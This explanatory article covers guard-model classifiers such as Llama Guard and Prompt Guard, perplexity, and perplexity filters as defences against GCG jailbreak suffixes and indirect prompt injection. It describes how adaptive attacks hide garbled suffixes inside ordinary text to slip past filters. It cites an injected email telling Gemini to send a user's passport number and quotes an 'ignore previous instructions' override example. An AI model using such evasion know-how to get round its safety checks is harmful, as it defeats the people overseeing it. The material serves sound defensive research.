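# Guard models, perplexity and unusual input

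## How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Companies run one alongside a chat model to check the user's prompt before the chat model answers, the reply before the user sees it, or both. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, with weights that anyone can download, and has published three more versions since. Other families include WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

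Guard models exist partly because people attack chat models with prompts built to get past the models' training. Many of these prompts contain strings that look like nonsense to a person and to which a language model assigns very low probability. A guard model is usually a language model too, but it computes something narrower than the probability of a text, so it may not flag these strings.

### From next-token prediction to a classifier

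A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which makes the outputs in those examples more probable.

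Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a classifier. They took opening prompts from conversations published by Anthropic, generated replies with an internal Llama model, and had Meta's red team (staff who look for ways to make a model misbehave) label each prompt and reply. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of them for training. The annotators threw out examples with badly formatted inputs or outputs, so the model probably saw little garbled text during fine-tuning. Training was short (500 steps, or about one pass through the data) but made a large difference. On one public benchmark, the original Llama 2 gave only malformed outputs, while Llama Guard gave "safe" or "unsafe".

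### Two prompts through the template

Before Llama Guard receives a user's prompt, software inserts it into a fixed template with four parts: an instruction to check for unsafe content, a numbered list of hazard categories, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The 2023 version had six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and self-harm. Later versions use a longer list based on the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full template for Llama Guard 3, in which the markers around the category list and the conversation are ordinary text. The guard model therefore processes the instruction, the categories and the user's words as one continuous document.

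Inan and colleagues use the harmless prompt "How do you buy a tiger in America?" as their example. The software puts this line into the conversation part and runs the model on the whole page. The most probable next token is "safe", and the output ends there.

Now suppose the user asks for help stealing the tiger from a zoo, and the rest of the page stays the same. Theft falls under criminal planning, the third category in the example, so the correct output is "unsafe", followed on a new line by the code O3. The model generates the code only after it has generated "unsafe", so the category is not an intermediate step toward the verdict.

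When the model classifies a reply, the template specifies the agent instead of the user and includes both messages. In the published example, the tiger question is safe, while a reply that suggests stealing a tiger from the zoo is "unsafe" under O3. Llama Guard does not fully separate classifying replies from classifying prompts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, sampled 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a single space. A blank reply is harmless regardless of the prompt, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after the safe prompts and 16% after the unsafe ones.

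The verdict depends on the list of categories the model is given. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and relabelled the example "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the listed categories. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing the list, without retraining the model. "Unsafe" means that the text violates a listed category, and none of the standard categories covers unintelligible or strange text. Llama Guard 4 works the same way, according to its entry in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

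### The verdict score

The generated word hides how close the decision was. The verdict score, the probability that the guard model gives to "unsafe", keeps that information. If u is the model's raw score for "unsafe" and s its raw score for "safe", then

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

With u = 1 and s = 3, this gives 2.72 / (2.72 + 20.09), or about 0.12. The result depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, so equal scores always give 0.5. Swapping the values in the example gives 0.88. Liu and colleagues use this formula for all the guard models they test. If a model's instructions call for "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful", they use the scores for those words instead.

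The formula ignores every token except "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.10 and "safe" 0.30, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other tokens. The verdict score is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, the same as if the model had given "unsafe" 0.25 and "safe" 0.75. The score has no value for "neither", so any text, however odd, gets a score somewhere between safe and unsafe.

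Liu and colleagues tested a prompt consisting of a single space. The verdict score was 0.25 for the original Llama Guard, 0.01 for Llama Guard 2 and about 0.10 for Llama Guard 3. For NVIDIA's guard model, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, it was 0.71, high enough to flag the blank prompt at the usual threshold. A prompt containing only the word "unsafe" raised the original Llama Guard's score to 0.82 but Llama Guard 2's only to 0.17. Neither prompt contains a request, so these differences come from the models' own biases.

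The verdict score is the probability of a label given the text, not the probability of the text. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a single verdict word lets a guard model rely on a few telling fragments and ignore the rest of the input. When they revealed a prompt to several guard models piece by piece, the score jumped at the phrase "credit card details", and the outcome depended on where the phrase stood in the sentence. They present this as an illustration, based on three variants of one prompt, and they are promoting a rival design. Their design works in the opposite direction, estimating how well the text itself fits the label "safe" and how well it fits "unsafe", then basing the verdict on the difference.

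### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To act on a verdict score, the operator compares it with a threshold. Meta uses 0.5 in its evaluation of Llama Guard 2. A harmless input above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful input below it is a false negative. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Take six invented prompts, three harmless ones with verdict scores of 0.05, 0.28 and 0.60, and three harmful ones with scores of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95:

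| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold gets all six prompts right, because one harmless prompt scores higher than one of the harmful ones, and only a better model can fix that. For this reason, Inan and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the model flags. At a threshold of 0.5, on prompts from their own test set, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864, so about one in eight of the prompts it flagged was harmless, and it missed about one in seven of the harmful ones.

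When harmful prompts are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card reports a recall of 0.943 and a false positive rate of 0.057 on English prompts. If those rates carried over to ordinary traffic, which they may not, and one prompt in a thousand were harmful, then out of 100,000 prompts the model would catch 94 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 5,700 harmless ones. An operator would then have a strong reason to raise the threshold and accept more misses. A single threshold also produces different miss rates for different categories. In Meta's internal test of Llama Guard 2 on replies, the model missed 4% of the violent crime examples and 28% of the self-harm examples.

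In practice the threshold gives less control than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard mostly gave the label they chose a probability above 90%. With so many scores near 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes few verdicts. The scores are also poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often the model is right. Averaged over seven sets of prompts, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 14 for WildGuard, which had the smallest gap of the six models. Some software has no threshold to adjust. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3, described on its page *Llama Guard*, looks for the word "unsafe" in the output and returns no score.

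### Encoder classifiers and prompt injection

Llama Guard is a generative guard model, which means it writes its verdict as text. Meta also makes Llama Prompt Guard 2, an encoder classifier. This small model converts the whole input into a set of numbers, and its final layer uses them to compute one score per label. It needs no template and takes no list of categories. In the example in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001, and a text that opens with an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the larger text-only Llama Guard 3. Both accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so users must split longer texts into segments.

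The two kinds of classifier also detect different things. Llama Guard classifies content safety, which concerns the subject of a text. Prompt Guard detects jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety features, and prompt injections, in which text from a user or third party makes a model carry out instructions that its developer did not intend. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card, Prompt Guard labels a prompt "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. An order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about the sea is therefore malicious, although it violates no hazard category. A polite request for help with a burglary is unsafe under Llama Guard's categories, but Prompt Guard's definition makes it benign. To interpret a report that some text "got past the guard", a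 reader needs to know which classifier was running and what its labels mean.

Prompt Guard also shows how much can depend on the threshold. On a private benchmark of jailbreaks, Meta measured the area under the curve of true against false positives, another summary over all thresholds. The area was 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for its 86-million-parameter successor, a small difference. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of benign prompts, the older model caught 21% of the attacks and the newer one caught 97.5%. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in the training objective that reduces overfitting to the benign examples in the training data. Meta also modified the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, to resist two kinds of unusual input, inserted spaces and broken-up words.

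### Optimised suffixes and two meanings of evasion

Much of the garbled text in attacks on chat models comes from automated search. An optimised suffix is a string that such a search finds and adds to a prompt to change a particular model's output, typically from a refusal to an answer. The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The result usually reads as nonsense because the search selects strings for their effect on the model, not for readability.

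The definition ties a suffix to a target. Researchers testing GCG commonly look at the chat model's reply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". That test doesn't measure how a guard model would score the same prompt. A guard model has different weights and a different task, so a suffix that changes the chat model's reply may raise, lower or not change the guard model's verdict score. An attacker can also search for a suffix that targets the guard model itself.

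Liu and colleagues tested guard models on prompts from several kinds of jailbreak attack, including GCG. WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its confidence was off by an average of 35 percentage points. A guard model can therefore classify strange-looking attacks well even when its confidence score is a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct.

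Garbled text evades a guard model only when it carries a harmful request and the verdict score stays below the threshold. This is a false negative, a failure at the task the model was trained for. If someone types random letters that carry no request, "safe" is the right verdict, however improbable the string.

A perplexity filter is a separate check that flags a prompt when its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, exceeds a threshold. The filter has no hazard categories, so even when it works correctly it passes harmful text written in fluent English, such as a question about how to commit a burglary. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 accordingly lists a perplexity filter among the external components that can help the guard model against attacks.

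## What perplexity measures and what it leaves out

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}))

Here p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) is the probability of token i given the earlier tokens. Its negative logarithm, the token's surprisal, is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so a high value means the model predicts the text badly.

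### The arithmetic

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.001, and so a surprisal of 6.91, raises the average to 2.42 and roughly quadruples the perplexity to about 11.2. In a text of 40 tokens with the same mix of probabilities, the same replacement would raise the perplexity only from 2.8 to 3.2.

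The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) interprets perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices a model has for the next token. A perplexity of 2.8 means that, on average, the model predicts the text as well as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1. If the model gives all tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the perplexity equals the size of the vocabulary. Perplexity is infinite if the model gives any token in the text a probability of zero.

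Published figures do not all use the same scale. Many papers report the average surprisal, under the name log-perplexity, and some use logarithms to base 2, giving a result in bits. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, report 2.765 bits per token for the opening sentence of an article on Welsh corgis, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2 to the power 2.765, or 6.8. A printed formula may also omit the division by n. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* first gives the formula for log-perplexity without the division, then includes it in the definition of its filter. Without the division, the result is a total that grows with every token, so *War and Peace* would score far higher than *The Little Prince* even if a model predicted the sentences of both equally well.

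### One text, different values

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, and largely on that model's training. The more a text resembles the training data, the lower its perplexity tends to be, according to the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023). Perplexity can approach 1 for text that was in the training data, if the model is powerful enough to have memorised it. A clause from a widely copied software licence may therefore have a lower perplexity than a simple sentence that nobody has written before. An ordinary Finnish sentence would have a high perplexity under a model trained only on English and a much lower one under a model trained on Finnish.

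A sentence's perplexity also depends on the text before it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured Wikipedia text with a large version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The sentence "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" had a perplexity of 188 on its own. The sentence before it, about Nero's rulings in favour of the lower class, had a perplexity of 77, and the two together had 61. GPT-2 works from left to right, so the second sentence cannot affect the probabilities in the first. After weighting by length, these figures imply a perplexity of roughly 40 for the second sentence when it follows the first. The name Nero, for example, is much easier to predict once it has appeared.

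Context can also change the tokens, since many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a text than after a space. A prompt's perplexity on its own therefore usually differs from its perplexity inside Llama Guard's template, where the prompt follows the instruction and the hazard categories.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

The tokenizer decides how many tokens share the total surprisal. Suppose two models give the same 12-character text the same overall probability, 1 in 4,096. The total surprisal is then 12 bits for both models, but their tokenizers split the text differently:

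| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 6 |
| Bits per token | 4 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 4 |
| Bits per character | 1 | 1 |

The models predict the text equally well, but Model A's perplexity is four times higher because its tokenizer produces fewer tokens, so the total is divided by a smaller number. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizers, describes the same effect as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes the difference in this example, since that number depends only on the text.

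Researchers more often divide by bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, and characters in many other scripts take two or more. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a model's average surprisal per token:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (average surprisal / ln 2)

The division by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits.

Vocabulary size causes a related problem. A larger vocabulary artificially raises perplexity, as *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) points out, because the model has more tokens to spread its probability over. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) use the extreme case of untrained models that give every token the same probability. A model like this with a vocabulary of 250 tokens has a perplexity of 250, and one with 50,000 tokens has a perplexity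 of 50,000.

Bits per byte corrects this only in part. When Schaeffer and Koyejo applied it to untrained models on English web text, the score still depended on the vocabulary size and was best at about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a large collection of text by turning frequent strings into single tokens. A common phrase then needs few tokens, so common text gets a better score even from a model that gives all tokens equal probability. If the tokenizer instead cuts the text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes, this advantage disappears and every untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte.

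Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizer. Bits per byte has the first two. It shows which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a text in fewer bits, but it does not separate what the model learned from what the tokenizer contributed. This limitation affects comparisons between versions of Llama Guard, which do not all use the same tokenizer.

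A lower score does not reliably indicate a more capable model either. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed models with the same network design and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte on a benchmark's text with its score on that benchmark. If models that predicted the text better also scored better, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was +0.02 for a test of grammar and −0.30 for a test of school mathematics, the strongest correlation among the four tests they examined.

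### Length, punctuation and repetition

Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because a larger share of their tokens come with plenty of context, which makes them easier to predict. After a page, the topic, names and style have narrowed down the many continuations that were plausible after the first word.

Wang and colleagues showed the effect in 2,786 texts from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated as good or featured. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became relatively stable only above 100 tokens. Kashtan and Kipnis, who use perplexity to look for edited sentences in machine-written articles, therefore compare each sentence with others of the same length. They exclude sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because their method does not work on them. They also note that the first sentence of a paragraph seems to have a higher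 perplexity than later ones. Many prompts to chat models are a single short sentence, so a high perplexity for such a prompt may be due mostly to its length.

Small changes in form can affect perplexity as much. When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from each text, a change a reader would hardly notice, the mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280. Removing all punctuation raised it to 690.

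Adding tokens to a text lowers its perplexity only if the added tokens have low surprisal themselves or make the later tokens easier to predict. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short, meaningful Chinese message with a perplexity of 17.21. With a long sequence of nonsense words in front of it, the perplexity fell to 5.85. The paper attributes the drop to the greater length, but since the nonsense made up most of the text, much of it must have been fairly predictable to the model.

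Repetition can make nonsense predictable. Once a phrase has appeared, a language model usually gives it a higher probability the next time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each text twelve times, the mean perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8, and perplexity rose for none of the texts. Their results for smaller changes are less clear. Repeating just the last token once lowered the mean from 412 to 235, even though perplexity rose in 70% of the texts. A few texts with enormous values dominate these means, so they are a poor guide to a typical text.

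A rigid pattern has a similar effect, even without exact repetition. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a fragment that lists video games, including WWE 2K14, WWE 2K15, WWE 2K16 and WWE 2K17. After a few items, the next title is easy to predict. The fragment's perplexity was 10.4, compared with 77 and 188 for the two plain sentences about Nero under the same model. A prompt that repeats one phrase fifty times would look very strange to a person, but it could easily have a lower perplexity than an ordinary question.

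### Perplexity and harm

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, measured three short film reviews with GPT-2. The last column converts their figures into average surprisal:

| Text | Perplexity | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 | 4.92 |
| This film is bad | 237 | 5.47 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 | 6.95 |

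Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the average surprisal by 0.55, while changing it to "goodd" leaves the meaning intact and raises the average by 2.03. A tokenizer is unlikely to have a single token for "goodd", so it probably splits the word into pieces that rarely occur together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor measure of whether a person would notice a change to a text. The example also shows that perplexity does not track meaning. A classifier of film reviews would have to change its label when "good" becomes "bad" and keep it when "good" becomes "goodd".

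Whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning. Requests for advice on feeding a neighbour's dog and on poisoning it can differ by one common verb. Both are fluent, and misspelling "feeding" might raise the perplexity more than replacing it with "poisoning".

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tests a filter whose threshold is the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language, so all of these requests pass. Depending on which of five language models calculated the perplexity, between 3% and 11% of ordinary instructions from another collection exceeded the threshold, meaning they were harder to predict than any of the harmful requests.

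### Perplexity and readability

A text can have high perplexity and still be readable. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of several machine-written continuations of a text under OLMo2-13B, an openly available language model. The highest perplexity belonged to a well-formed continuation in which the word "carrot" modified "sound", an odd but readable combination. The continuation was also short, which left the model little context for its unusual words. A continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities.

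Text that reads as nonsense can also have low perplexity if it appeared often in the model's training data. Designers fill page layouts with a scrambled Latin passage that begins "Lorem ipsum". The passage has no coherent meaning, so it counts as garbled text, but it appears on so many web pages that a model trained on them can probably predict long stretches of it. A random string of the same length would look no worse to most readers but would have a far higher perplexity.

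### Distance from a classifier's training data

Low perplexity suggests that a text resembles what the language model was trained on. A guard model's ability to label text also depends on the much smaller set of labelled examples used to fine-tune it.

A paragraph from a Spanish tenancy agreement could have low perplexity under a general language model and still be unlike anything in a guard model's training set of chat prompts. Conversely, if developers fine-tune a guard model on thousands of misspelt prompts, a new misspelt prompt will be close to its training data even if a separate language model gives it a high perplexity. These examples are inferred from the definitions, not measured. Measuring how far a text is from a guard model's training data requires comparing it with that data, which another model's perplexity does not do.

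### Uncertainty about the label

A guard model is uncertain about a prompt's label when its verdict score is close to 0.5. Perplexity doesn't measure this uncertainty, because it concerns the prompt's wording. The question "How do I open a car door without the key?" is fluent, but it could come from the owner or a thief, so a score near 0.5 would be reasonable. Random letters with no request have very high perplexity, but their label is obvious.

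*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) describes a set of logic problems and a second version with the same logical structure but invented words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery". The invented words raised the perplexity from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity did not reliably predict how well language models solved the problems. The experiment measured performance, not confidence, and Liu and colleagues' calibration results show that the two can differ in guard models.

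The probability of the verdict word can be low even when a guard model is confident about the label. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprisal of a multiple-choice answer into two main parts: a format term, for giving one of the listed options at all, and a decision term, for choosing that option over the others. The same split applies to a verdict. If a guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.099 and "unsafe" 0.001, the word "safe" has a perplexity of about 10, almost entirely because the two labels have a combined probability of only 0.1. The verdict score reflects only the decision term, and at 0.01 it is a confident "safe".

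## Detecting attacks by perplexity, and where this fails

Perplexity filtering depends on three assumptions: attacks are garbled, garbled text has high perplexity, and harmless prompts don't have high perplexity. In 2023 these were roughly true of GCG suffixes and, with more exceptions, of ordinary prompts. Later tests showed that each assumption holds under narrower conditions.

### The first tests

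Neel Jain and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran an early test in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used GCG to find 20-token suffixes that worked on two openly available chat models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They added these suffixes to AdvBench requests and tried the combined prompts on five chat models of 6 or 7 billion parameters.

The threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter only has to detect the suffix. A second version splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any window has a higher perplexity than every window in the plain requests.

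Both filters caught almost all the prompts with suffixes. The whole-prompt version let through at most 1% of them on any of the five models. Detection did not depend on whether the attack would have worked. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded in 96% of cases on Guanaco and only 4% on ChatGLM-6B, but the filter flagged nearly all of them on both.

The filters also blocked some harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, an average of 93.7% passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. Results differed widely between models. Windowing lowered the pass rate from 94.3% to 83.9% on Guanaco but raised it from 95.7% to 97.5% on ChatGLM. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless prompt in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of discarding them. One option they tested was to have a second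 model paraphrase the prompt. This cut the attack's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5% but lowered performance on ordinary instructions by about 10%.

They also tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, which searched for suffixes that were both fluent and effective. The more weight the search gave to fluency, the less the suffixes worked. Once the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, only 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffixes did little better than the bare requests. Attackers of image classifiers, by contrast, routinely achieve both goals at once.

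In the same paper, the attack worked better when the search aimed for fluent suffixes of 10 tokens instead of 20. The average success rate rose from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues limited the search to the computing budget of the original GCG attack, 513,000 model evaluations, and warned that better search methods might soon change these results.

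### How averaging hides a garbled passage

Perplexity averages over the whole prompt, so ordinary text can hide a garbled passage. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), followed by 20 garbled tokens with an average of 9 nats:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80 | 3.0 | 20 |
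| Garbled text | 20 | 9.0 | 8,103 |
| Whole prompt | 100 | 4.2 | 67 |

The average over the whole prompt is (80 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 4.2, so its perplexity is exp(4.2), or about 67. Many harmless prompts score higher. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass this prompt even though a fifth of it is nonsense.

With only 10 ordinary tokens before the same garbled passage, the average would be 7.0 and the perplexity about 1,100, enough to trigger the filter. The AdvBench requests that Jain and colleagues quote are single sentences of roughly 10 to 15 words, so a 20-token suffix made up much of each prompt and was easier for the whole-prompt filter to detect. The same suffix would have raised the average much less in a long conversation or after a pasted document.

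In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) turned this weakness into an attack. To avoid arguments about what counts as harmful, they called an output unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word, put a perplexity filter in front of them, and asked 285 questions meant to elicit it. The defence succeeded every time against ordinary GCG suffixes on all three models.

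Kim and colleagues then attacked with full knowledge of the filter and the models' weights. The defence success rate fell to 0% on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on the third. The prompts still contained a garbled suffix, but almost all of them had lower overall perplexity than every natural question in the comparison.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack, but they tested only the perplexity of the whole prompt. The suffix itself was still improbable, so a windowed filter would have had a good chance of finding it.

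In the worked example, splitting the prompt into windows of ten tokens gives eight windows with a perplexity of about 20 and two garbled windows with a perplexity of about 8,100, so any threshold between these values flags the prompt. Adding more ordinary text does not change the perplexity of the garbled windows, unless the added context affects the token probabilities.

Window boundaries matter more for short passages. A run of 20 garbled tokens contains at least one complete window of ten wherever the boundaries fall, but a run of 10 may lie half in one window and half in the next. Each of these windows averages 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400, so a threshold of 1,000 misses both. This may partly explain why the 10-token suffixes passed the windowed filter more often in Jain and colleagues' test.

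Checking a prompt in windows also makes false positives more likely, because one unusual stretch is enough to trigger the filter. If each window of harmless text had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 20-token prompt would have about a 1% chance of a false positive, and a 200-token prompt would have a 9.5% chance. An operator can raise the threshold, but the filter then misses more of the milder attacks.

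### Harmless prompts with high perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked more closely at the premise that harmless prompts have low perplexity. They used GCG to generate 1,407 attack prompts and collected about 175,000 harmless ones, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests to find code. They measured the perplexity of all the prompts with GPT-2.

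Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. One group of exceptions scored below 18. Their suffixes were still the row of exclamation marks that the search starts from, which looks odd but is easy to predict because it repeats. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts from the attacks because the exclamation marks had no effect on the chat model. Every remaining attack prompt scored above 200.

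Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most were single words or short phrases from a conversation, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings, irregular symbols or words from other languages. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the same model to measure a perplexity of 1,045 for the misspelt film review "This film is goodd", so a filter set at 1,000 would flag it.

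Length separates many of these cases. An attack prompt is long because it contains a full request and a suffix, while the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They compared it with a threshold on perplexity alone, using the F2 score, a variant of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. The best threshold was almost exactly 1,000 and scored 87.2% on the test prompts, while the classifier scored 94.2%.

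The published scores and counts allow a rough estimate of the number of errors behind these percentages. The plain threshold missed about 25 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set and flagged a few dozen of some 26,000 harmless prompts. The classifier missed four attacks and flagged about one harmless prompt.

That false positive rate is far below the 6.3% in Jain and colleagues' test, even for the plain threshold. The two studies used different language models, thresholds and prompts, so the difference is weak evidence of which filter is better. Two thirds of Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts came from one collection of instructions, and they acknowledge that a sample closer to real conversations would have been better. A service whose users paste in code or switch between languages would probably see more false positives. Taking length into account would not prevent all of them, since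 a long passage of unusual code can resemble a GCG prompt in both perplexity and length.

### When attacks are rare

As with Llama Guard 3, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when attacks are rare. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that the filter catches every attack. Out of 100,000 prompts, it correctly flags 100. At a false positive rate of 6.3%, the average for Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter, it also flags about 6,290 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only 1.6% of the flagged prompts are attacks.

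The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, still assuming that the filter catches every attack:

| False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% (Jain and colleagues' windowed filter) | 8,891 | 1.1% |
| 6.3% (their whole-prompt filter) | 6,294 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks would drop to 0.16% at a false positive rate of 6.3%. The calculation already assumes that every attack is detected, so only fewer false positives or more attacks in the traffic would raise the share.

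Whether such a filter is useful depends on what happens to flagged prompts. If the service refuses them, it refuses more than 60 harmless prompts for every attack it stops. If staff review them, one case in 64 is an attack, and Alon and Kamfonas mention the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. This many false alarms is more acceptable if a flag only triggers a slower automatic check, which would have to process about 6,400 prompts instead of 100,000 but would miss any attack the filter let through.

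### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on a different problem, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves. In their main example, a user asks Gemini, Google's chat model, to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter examines only the retrieved text, so the user's own words do not make an attack harder to detect.

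The researchers at Google DeepMind generated the hidden instructions with three automated methods. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce natural language. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks.

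The filter detected garbled attacks best with windows of 20 tokens, catching 81% with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. Jain and colleagues had found 10 tokens best for their suffixes, so the right window size seems to depend on the attack and the data. Shi and colleagues add that text containing code, web addresses or mathematics may need a different threshold. A threshold calibrated on emails could produce many more false positives when the model retrieves a programming manual.

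In later tests on Gemini 2.0, they measured how often an attack obtained the passport number without triggering the filter. They again set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. For each method, they reported the most successful attack text it had produced:

| Method | Text | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | Natural language | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
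| Beam Search | Includes random-looking tokens | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | Natural language | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The 97.8% for Beam Search is surprising, since the filter is meant to catch that method's output. The reason is probably that the detection rates for Gemini 1.5 cover all the attack texts, while the table covers only the best one. Even if a filter catches three quarters of the texts, an attacker can reuse a single text that gets through.

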